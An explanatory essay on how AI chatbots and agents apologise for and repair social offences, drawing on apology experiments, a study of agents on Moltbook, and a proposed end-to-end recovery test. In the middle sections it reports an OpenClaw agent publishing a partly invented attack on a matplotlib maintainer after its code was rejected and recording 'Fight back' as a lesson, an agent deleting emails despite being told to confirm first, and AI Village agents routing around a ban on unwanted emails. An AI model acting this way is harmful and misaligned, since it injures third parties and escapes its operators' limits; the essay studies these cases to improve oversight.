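The best detector, trained on both human and generated conversations, scored an F1 of 69.7 out of 100, compared with 59.4 for GPT-3.5, which had no special training. The best score for impact was 78.3. These figures come from small or old models, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. The labels were also uncertain. Agreement between annotators, measured by kappa, was 0.68 on whether a line broke a norm and 0.59 on its impact, and a chief annotator had to settle disagreements in 28% of the reviewed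 conversations.

Six annotators reviewed remedies for 100 norm violations and judged that 96% of the human-written remedies and 87% of ChatGPT's resolved the problem. Longer remedies were not more effective. Of four smaller models that Zhan and colleagues trained, the one that wrote by far the longest remedies scored 1.37 for effectiveness on a scale from 1 to 3, while the best scored 2.33.

A RENOVI remedy for the joke would be something like "I'm sorry to hear about your father. Here is how to cancel his contract." That is what the chatbot should have written, so the method could work well as a check on drafts. Once the woman has read the joke, though, a corrected version that doesn't mention it would look like an attempt to pretend it never happened. The justification can teach an offender why a remark was rude, but the woman doesn't need a chatbot to explain why jokes about her father's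 death are hurtful.

*NormGenesis* (2025) includes conversations in English, Korean and Chinese in which a speaker breaks a norm, for instance by interrupting a professor, and then repairs the damage by admitting fault, expressing remorse and taking a conciliatory tone.

The offenders in both collections are people, so the collections can't show whether people would accept the same apologies from a machine. A human shop assistant who joked about a death could truthfully say "I feel awful", and the customer might forgive them because they looked mortified or had been on their feet all day. A chatbot can use the same words, but without the circumstances that make them convincing.

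### What people want from a chatbot's apology

Ashktorab and colleagues compared three kinds of apology from chatbots. They started from the philosopher Nick Smith's twelve features of an ideal apology, which include getting the facts right, accepting responsibility, recognising the harm, committing to reform and feeling appropriate emotions. Each kind of apology emphasised different features. A rote apology was just "I'm sorry". An explanatory apology added the cause of the mistake. An empathic apology began "I'm so sorry" and described the harm the mistake might have done.

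The 162 participants read short conversations in which a chatbot made a mistake with a user called Alice. It gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a reference to a research paper, or suggested nursing or teaching after she said she liked solving problems and working in teams. In the last case, Alice asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. Participants then saw two apologies side by side, each followed by the same correction, and chose the one they preferred. Each participant compared every pair of apologies for every mistake, which produced 1,326 usable choices.

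| Mistake | Most to least preferred | Clear differences |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | Between all three |
| Sexist career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Empathic ahead of both others |
| Invented reference | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None after correcting for multiple comparisons |

Explanatory apologies ranked first overall. In about half of the cases where participants chose one, they said they appreciated the explanation. After the sexist advice, the chatbot blamed stereotypes in its training data, and some participants took this as an excuse, which helps explain why the explanatory apology did worse there. Across all the mistakes, 12% of the reasons for rejecting an explanatory apology concerned excuses or shifting the blame, and 19% concerned unnecessary information.

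People also disagreed about whether the sexist advice deserved much of an apology. In their comments, 40% called it a minor error and 19% a major one. One participant thought Alice was "overly sensitive", while another saw "blatant sexism". People who enjoyed casual conversation with chatbots tended to prefer empathic apologies, while those who did not were more likely to choose rote ones.

The bereavement joke resembles the sexist advice more than the wrong reservation time, because both are hurtful, not just inaccurate. That weakly supports an empathic apology. The experiment used only one conversation for each kind of mistake, so participants' preference may have come from the particular wording. They were also imagining themselves in Alice's place, and she was always satisfied in the end. They had to choose between apologies, so the experiment can't show whether they would have preferred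 a plain correction with no apology.

A designer can combine more elements than these. Harland and colleagues identify twelve components of an apology and illustrate them with a waiter who looks at his phone and spills coffee on a customer's book. The waiter says sorry, accepts the blame, describes the damage, explains how it happened, admits that he was irresponsible, expresses regret, promises to keep his phone away, offers to replace the book and asks for forgiveness. The other three components are in his behaviour: he listens, shows concern and then does what he said he would.

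Most of these suit a waiter better than a chatbot. The chatbot can honestly say sorry in the conventional sense, admit that it made the remark, name the harm and offer practical help. It should explain itself only if the explanation is true, and promise to change only if the company will make sure it does. It should not ask for forgiveness, because that gives the woman something else to deal with. A suitable message might be: "I'm sorry. I shouldn't have joked about your father's death. I can cancel the contract now, and you don't need to send anything else."

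### Objections to apologies by machines

An apology that names the wrong offence can make things worse. "Sorry for any confusion" would suggest that the woman had failed to understand the joke. In Smith's ideal apology, the offender recognises the actual harm rather than some smaller fault. An agent can do this only if it knows what it did wrong. On the SHREC benchmark, even the best model often picked the wrong reason for a robot's error.

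The agent should name a specific offence only when it is fairly sure which one it committed. Suppose that naming the right offence is worth 3, naming the wrong one is worth −2, and a general "I'm sorry, that was a poor reply" is worth 1. If q is the probability that the agent has identified the right offence, it should name the offence when 3q − 2(1 − q) > 1, which simplifies to q > 0.6. These values are made up, but the threshold will be high whenever a wrong guess is insulting. The joke is an easy case, but for an email like the one to Rob Pike, where recipients objected to several different things, a general apology from a person would be safer.

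Apologizing also takes a chatbot no effort. An apology from a person is meaningful partly because people often find it hard to say sorry, but a language model can produce a moving apology in a second and another one a minute later. Apologies also lose their effect when repeated. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which a robot's apologies, explanations and promises did less to restore people's view of its ability and integrity as its violations mounted up.

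The best way to judge a repair is by what follows it. *From Apology to Action* (2026), a study of language-model agents that could apologise to each other and transfer compensation, found that the size of the payment, the accompanying message and the agents' later behaviour conveyed different information. It recommends evaluating repair by observable outcomes rather than by how apologetic the language is. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) makes a similar point about online communities, where norms are visible in whether a challenged member comes back, repairs the damage and later adjusts. The phone company can back its apology with action by having a person complete the cancellation for the woman and by changing the chatbot's behaviour.

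Many people doubt that a machine can be sorry. Smith's ideal apology requires sincere intentions and feelings such as guilt or sympathy, and chatbots arguably have neither. In the chatbot experiment, about two-thirds of participants' comments on whether chatbots resemble people stressed that chatbots lack human qualities such as emotions or consciousness.

Ashktorab and colleagues reply that their experiment doesn't depend on this. The chatbot's words may be only "quasi-apologies", but it is enough that they would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely. Participants who thought chatbots had less agency were more likely to prefer the empathic version, and participants gave fake emotion as the reason for only about 2% of rejections of empathic apologies. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, cite a study in which apologies from an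 AI agent worked better than human ones when the failure had a technical or outside cause, but worse when the cause was internal or a human error.

This shows that a machine's apology can be useful, but not that it is honest. "I feel terrible about this" probably misleads the woman even if it comforts her. However, an apology can also be useful in ways that don't require feelings. As Harland and colleagues explain, it can affirm a shared standard of conduct and let the recipient know what to expect in future. "I shouldn't have joked about that" affirms the standard without claiming any emotion. For a serious offence, the company should apologise too, because it chose to use the chatbot and can commit to changing it. In almost a third of their comments on responsibility, participants said that the people behind the chatbot were in control.

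The person affected by a problem often has to do much of the repair. In *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot called Epi, which sometimes dropped a ball or failed to grasp one. Participants physically helped the robot, tried to work out what it was doing, monitored it and comforted it. These failures were mechanical, but people can do similar work after an offence. The woman may have to explain what was wrong, rewrite her request without mentioning her father and then tell the chatbot that it's all right.

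Zhu and colleagues recommend sharing this work between the person and the agent. They base this on an experiment on breakdowns in understanding, in which people most liked both sides learning each other's phrasing, liked it less when only the agent adapted, and least when they had to do all the adapting themselves. Zhu and colleagues also cite research in which repetitions and requests for clarification made an agent seem less intelligent. Sharing the work is reasonable when neither side is at fault, but it is harder to justify after an offence. Only the woman knows how much the joke hurt, so the chatbot can't do everything without her. But it can make her contribution optional by apologising, finishing the task and offering a way to reach a person if she wants one.

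### Remedies for different offences

The table lists suggested remedies for some common offences. Most of these remedies are extrapolations, because the evidence comes from other failures, from human offenders or from people imagining themselves in someone else's place.

| Offence | Plausible remedy | Evidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurtful remark, such as the bereavement joke | A brief apology that names the remark, followed by help with the task | Ashktorab and colleagues found that people preferred an empathic apology after sexist advice | No one in the experiment was grieving or personally hurt |
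| Stereotyping a user | Accept responsibility and correct the advice without blaming the training data | The same experiment, in which some participants saw the explanation as an excuse | One scenario with one set of wordings |
| Interrupting, or pushing between people | Stop or move away, with a word of apology | Bassetti and colleagues describe apologies that others then play down | They based the table on human interaction and did not test it on robots |
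| Tactless reply caused by a misunderstanding | Apologise for the hurt and explain what the agent misunderstood | Zhu and colleagues cite research in which regret and explanation worked best together | The research measured the recovery of trust, not of hurt feelings |
| Taking someone's turn, time or money | Give it back or make up for it, then apologise | Compensation did best in *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* | An online experiment, so people may respond differently to a robot in the room |
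| Repeated pestering | Stop, without another apology each time | *WSM-Aware HRI* cites research in which spoken repairs wore out with repetition | It concerns trust in ability and integrity, not annoyance |
| Unwanted message to a stranger | Send nothing more, and have a person answer any complaint | The AI Village agent's emailed apology to Guido van Rossum was another unwanted message | A single case with no comparison |

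## Changing the conduct and checking that the repair worked

After an agent apologises, somebody still has to repair what damage they can, change the agent's behaviour and find out whether the change lasts. In February 2026, for example, a software agent publicly attacked a volunteer programmer, apologised, and went on sending code to other projects while the attack stayed online.

### The matplotlib incident

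The volunteer, Scott Shambaugh, helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib and gave his side in a blog post, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, and three follow-ups. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model use accounts, files and tools with little supervision. It offered matplotlib a small change that made one operation 36% faster in its own test. Shambaugh closed the request because the project accepts new code only if a human who understands it is involved. The project had also set this task aside as practice for newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer writing it up than the change itself would have taken him.

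The agent looked up his earlier contributions and, on 11 February, published a post about him of roughly 1,100 words. The post accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting his "little fiefdom", and some of its details were invented. The agent then linked to the post from the closed request.

In a second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent listed what it had learned, including "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It noted, as a technical obstacle, that its first link to the attack had the wrong address. It deleted that comment and posted a correct one within two hours, but it recorded the attack itself as a success.

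The agent later apologised in the discussion of its code and in a new post. Willison (2026) wrote on 12 February, in a note also titled *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that the agent still appeared to be "running riot" across open-source projects.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In the statement Shambaugh quotes, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. When the agent reported the complaints, the operator replied only, "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes an apology to Shambaugh that began "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you".

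Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account became inactive. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* (2026), the agent's profile carried a notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" and that the operator was deleting the virtual machine it ran on.

### Evidence about the agent's autonomy

The public record is solid on what the account did and much weaker on who decided to do it.

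| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account offered the code, published the attack, apologised and kept offering code elsewhere | Public posts and GitHub records |
| Software ran the account for most of that time | 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night, with the attack eight hours in |
| The operator neither ordered the attack nor read it first | The word of an anonymous operator |
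| The agent chose to attack without any human prompting | An inference from all of the above |

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The 59 hours show that nobody was steering the agent the whole time. But Shambaugh told an actuarial magazine, in Weiss's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack took only an hour or two and that someone could have steered that part. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this by itself, but said an operator could easily prompt one to do it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* uses the word "allegedly".

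The agent's own account adds little. It wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments, and that this guidance came only after the incident. But according to Shambaugh, it also claimed to have deployed itself and given itself the guidance.

The damage to Shambaugh is the same in all three cases, but the right correction differs. New instructions might stop an agent that acted alone, but they wouldn't stop an operator who had ordered the attack from ordering another.

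### What the apology repaired

The apology probably repaired very little, because it was addressed to Shambaugh, who told Weiss that the attack didn't bother him personally. He worried instead about readers who would believe it, and about what similar agents might do to others. His impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. An apology in a separate post would not have reached someone who followed a link to the attack.

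The agent did not attack anyone else, as far as Shambaugh could tell. It is unclear whether the apology was the reason, because the agent ran for only about another week and the operator says it had new guidance by then. We also don't know how many more maintainers turned its code down.

A correction at the top of the attack post would have done more, because later readers would have seen it first. It could have identified the false claims and explained why the project had closed the request. Deleting the post would have been simpler, but it would have removed evidence, and Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. An operator should therefore ask the person harmed whether they prefer a correction or deletion, and save a copy before taking anything down.

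Other offences are easier to undo. A robot can give back the turn it took, and an operator can delete a stranger's address from the agent's contact list. But the agent should not have full discretion over the repair, because *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) found that agents repeatedly failed to keep their responses proportionate.

### Whether agents come back when someone objects

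The matplotlib agent at least returned to the dispute, which almost no agents do on Moltbook, a forum where AI agents talk to each other. In *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026) studied Moltbook from its launch in late January 2026 to 17 February. They paired five of its communities with similar ones on Reddit, using Reddit comments from before chatbots were common.

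The team looked for challenges, which are replies that dispute a comment's accuracy, evidence, meaning or appropriateness. A program searched for them using phrases such as "source?" and "that's wrong". It then searched for repairs by the challenged author, using phrases such as "I meant" and "you're right". Because people and agents can repair a mistake without those phrases, the team also had GPT-5.4 read the exchanges.

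| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment, not the original post | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that get a reply from anyone | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges that the author answers directly with a repair phrase | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Challenges followed by a substantive repair, according to GPT-5.4 | 47.4% | 2.4% |
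| Challenges after which the author returns, the exchange continues and the author makes a substantive repair | 34.4% | 0.4% |

The last row is the closest to a completed recovery, and on Moltbook it covers four of 1,005 cases. A stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found substantive repairs after 22.2% of the challenges on Reddit and 1.5% of those on Moltbook. The two models give different repair rates for people, but both give much lower rates for agents.

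The phrase search worked badly on agents' writing. Of the challenges flagged by the search that GPT-5.4 checked, it confirmed only 22% on Moltbook, compared with 66% on Reddit. When Zhang and colleagues correct for this, the gap in replies falls from about 33-fold to about 11-fold. People may also have written some of the Moltbook posts, since Shambaugh cites an early estimate that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the site's activity.

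Much of the gap has nothing to do with criticism. Moltbook agents mostly posted once and left, and they rarely returned after any reply, hostile or friendly. On Reddit, authors returned after a challenge only 6.1 percentage points more often than after another reply at a similar place in the same thread.

In a sample of 100 of the clearer Moltbook challenges, the challenged author returned in eight cases, and both models counted four of those returns as substantive repairs. The other four included a joke that changed the subject and some vague flattery.

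To find out what would lead to more repairs, Zhang and colleagues gave four models a claim and told them that somebody had replied. Showing the model the objection raised the share of responses with a repair phrase by 7 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model and settings. For GPT-5.4, the share was 40.9% when it read the objection, 7.8% when it didn't, and 7.3% when it read a harmless comment of the same length. Telling the model it had a reply had a smaller effect, and slightly reduced repairs for one model.

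A response containing "sorry" may not repair anything, and most of these disputes were about ideas and facts rather than manners. But an operator who forwards a complaint to an agent should still include the complaint itself rather than a summary such as "negative feedback received", since this takes little effort.

### Putting the lesson where the agent will meet it

An agent can fully understand a complaint in one session and have no memory of it in the next. The matplotlib agent's personality file, which the operator published, contains the line "Each session, you wake up fresh" and explains that the agent's files are its memory. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that OpenClaw copies certain text files into the model's prompt at the start of each turn, so the model doesn't have to look them up.

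An agent's blog posts are not among the files it loads when a session starts. If the agent's apology existed only on its blog, a later session could have started without the apology but with the instruction "Don't stand down", which is in the published personality file. That file doesn't mention the incident, but this doesn't prove that the agent forgot, because the operator may have published an old version or the agent may have kept the lesson in another file.

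| Where the lesson is | When it takes effect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The current conversation | Until the conversation ends | Every later conversation |
| A blog post or activity log | Only if the agent looks it up | Most later sessions |
| One agent's memory file | Whenever the software loads the file | Other copies of the agent |
| Instructions that all copies share | In every session | Sessions in which the model disregards them |
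| A block or approval step in the software | Whenever the agent tries the action | Other ways of causing the same offence |
| The model's training | Whenever the agent uses that model | Other models |

Only the last three rows are useful for a chatbot without lasting memory. The phone company's chatbot may apologise well for its joke about a customer's dead father and still make the same joke to the next bereaved customer an hour later. The company has to add the lesson from the first conversation to the instructions for every conversation. If it runs 500 copies of the chatbot at once, a note in one copy's file doesn't change the other 499.

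Some lessons apply to only one person. "Call her Dr Hughes" belongs in Dr Hughes's record, where any copy of the agent that deals with her can find it. Putting it in the shared instructions would be pointless, and if it were stored only in one robot's memory, she would have to correct the robot on the next floor too.

Written instructions also survive a change of model, unlike training. The matplotlib operator switched between models from several companies, so anything trained into one model would have been lost at the next switch. But instructions can fail. Willison (2026) quotes a user who had told an OpenClaw agent to "confirm before acting" and then watched it delete emails from their inbox. The user couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. Where a repeat would do real harm, the operator should remove the agent's ability to act without approval, as the AI Village staff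 eventually did for messages to strangers.

The agent should not be the only author of its lessons. *Two Hours of War* was a careful review of an incident, but an agent that loaded it into every session would have become more likely to attack people. The matplotlib operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added to the personality file, which the agent could edit. A person should approve any lesson about how to treat people, and the file should keep a dated history of its changes.

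### How widely to apply the lesson

A lesson can be too narrow to prevent the next offence or so broad that it stops the agent from doing useful work. The table compares four versions of the matplotlib lesson, with guesses about how an agent would apply each one to new cases.

| Lesson | Another project rejects its code | A forum moderator removes its comment | A maintainer asks for its honest objections |
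|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't write about Scott Shambaugh" | May attack | May attack | Answers |
| "Act more professional" | Unclear | Unclear | Probably answers |
| "Don't publish anything about a person because they turned down or removed your work" | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack | Answers |
| "Never disagree with anyone" | Doesn't attack | Doesn't attack | Withholds its objections |

An instruction to change the chatbot's conduct works best when it names both the conduct and the situation. For the phone company, "no jokes" would make the chatbot stiff with a customer who is joking with it, and "no jokes about a customer's father" would still allow one about her mother. "No jokes when a customer mentions a death, an illness or another loss" rules out the offence but still allows jokes in most other conversations. An operator can find such a wording by asking what made the conduct offensive,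 then testing the answer on cases that share that feature and cases that only look similar.

AI Village's first ban was too narrow, since the agents switched from unwanted emails to unwanted code. Operators should expect something similar whenever a rule blocks one way of pursuing a goal but leaves the goal unchanged.

### Who answers for it

An agent can't pay compensation, and its promises last only until its instructions change. Shambaugh told Weiss that changing an agent's core personality amounts to shutting it down and starting another. If so, a reformed agent can't be relied on to keep the old one's promises, although the operator is still the same.

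An operator can pause an agent, take away its accounts, require approval for its posts or delete it. In a comment that Shambaugh reproduces, the matplotlib agent wrongly claimed that an operator, unlike a boss who can retrain or dismiss a subordinate, can do little to an agent "beyond adding a system prompt note". The agent's operator had all four options for six days but, by their own account, sent only five words.

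Responsibility is hard to enforce when nobody knows who the operator is. Shambaugh told Weiss that finding this operator might have required a court order to GitHub for an email address, then another to the email provider. He thinks model developers, makers of tools such as OpenClaw, and operators all need to provide safeguards, and he considers the division of legal responsibility unsettled.

An operator can act while the law is unsettled. Before the agent contacts anyone, the operator can publish a working contact address on the agent's profile, name a person who reads the messages and give that person the means to stop the agent. Any apology from that person should be unconditional, without phrases like "if anyone was offended".

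### A test of the whole recovery

Testing each step separately can't show whether an agent recovers from an offence, so an operator needs to test the whole sequence on people, from detection to a later follow-up. No study described so far has done this, but the following procedure would.

1. **Plant offences and harmless look-alikes.** Prepare pairs that differ in one relevant fact. The robot interrupts two people to announce a parcel, or to tell them that their taxi is leaving. The chatbot jokes after a customer mentions a death, or after the customer has made a joke. Script only the remark or action in question, then let the agent carry on by itself.
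2. **Include a group without repair.** Assign people at random. For half of them, switch the recovery behaviour off, so that the agent simply continues with the task.
3. **Vary the recipients.** Recruit from all the groups the agent will affect, including people who never chose to use it, and report the results for each group.
4. **Keep the experimenter out of view,** because people react differently when someone else is watching.
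5. **Ask the recipients privately.** After the session, show them the moment again and ask whether it broke an expectation, how much it bothered them and whether the agent put it right.
6. **Return some weeks later.** Start a new session, preferably with another copy of the agent, and create an opportunity for the same offence, a similar one and a harmless look-alike.

The offences must be mild, and participants should agree beforehand that the agent may behave badly. At the end, a person should explain the test and apologise to everyone, including those who got no repair. An agent may find it easier to see the fault in a joke that a tester scripted than in one of its own, so testers should also count the offences it commits unprompted.

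| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Missed offences | Offences that drew no response from the agent, as a share of those that recipients confirmed |
| Needless apologies | Apologies after look-alikes that bothered nobody, as a share of those look-alikes |
| Recipients' judgement | Share who say the agent put things right, minus the share in the group without repair who are equally content |
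| Repeat offences | Share of later opportunities in which the agent offends in the same or a similar way |
| Over-correction | Share of later look-alikes in which the agent avoids conduct that would have been fine |

Hurt feelings, like lost trust, can recover without any repair. Suppose 60 of 100 people who get a repair end up content, compared with 45 of 100 who get none. The repair then made a difference to about 15 people in 100. With groups this size, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 1 to 29, so the test barely distinguishes a useful repair from a useless one. Halving the width of the interval would take four times as many people.

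Changes over time need the same caution. Zhang and colleagues found that Reddit users wrote more tentatively after somebody first challenged them. But when the team repeated the analysis with a made-up date before the challenge, the change was 1.8 times as large on average, so the users were evidently changing anyway. Much of the apparent effect also disappeared when the team left out the first one or two comments after the challenge. An operator should therefore compare an agent that has recorded a lesson with one that has not, and ignore good behaviour in the first few minutes.

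A clean record is strong evidence that the repair worked only if the agent has had many chances to repeat the offence. If an agent has 30 independent chances and never repeats it, its true repeat rate could still be almost 10%, because an agent with that rate would produce the same clean record about one time in 20.

### How losses compound

An offence is repaired only if every step succeeds, so moderate success at each one can produce a poor result overall. As an illustration, suppose an agent catches 60% of offences, judges 77% of those rightly and satisfies 60% of the recipients it then responds to:

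0.60 × 0.77 × 0.60 ≈ 0.28

Of 100 offences, the agent notices 60, judges about 46 of them correctly and satisfies about 28 recipients. Noticing 90 offences would raise the number of satisfied recipients to about 42, while judging all 60 correctly would raise it only to 36.

The success rate for each step has to be measured on the cases that got through the previous step. A detector may catch mostly loud complaints, which are easy to judge but come from people who are hard to satisfy. Multiplying success rates from separate studies of detection, judgment and apology would miss such connections, while testing the whole sequence would include them.

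Even the figure of 28 may overstate the effect of the agent's recovery behaviour. If 45% of recipients would have been content without any repair, as in the example above, then so would about 21 of the 46 who got a response. The recovery behaviour would then have made the difference for about seven people in 100.
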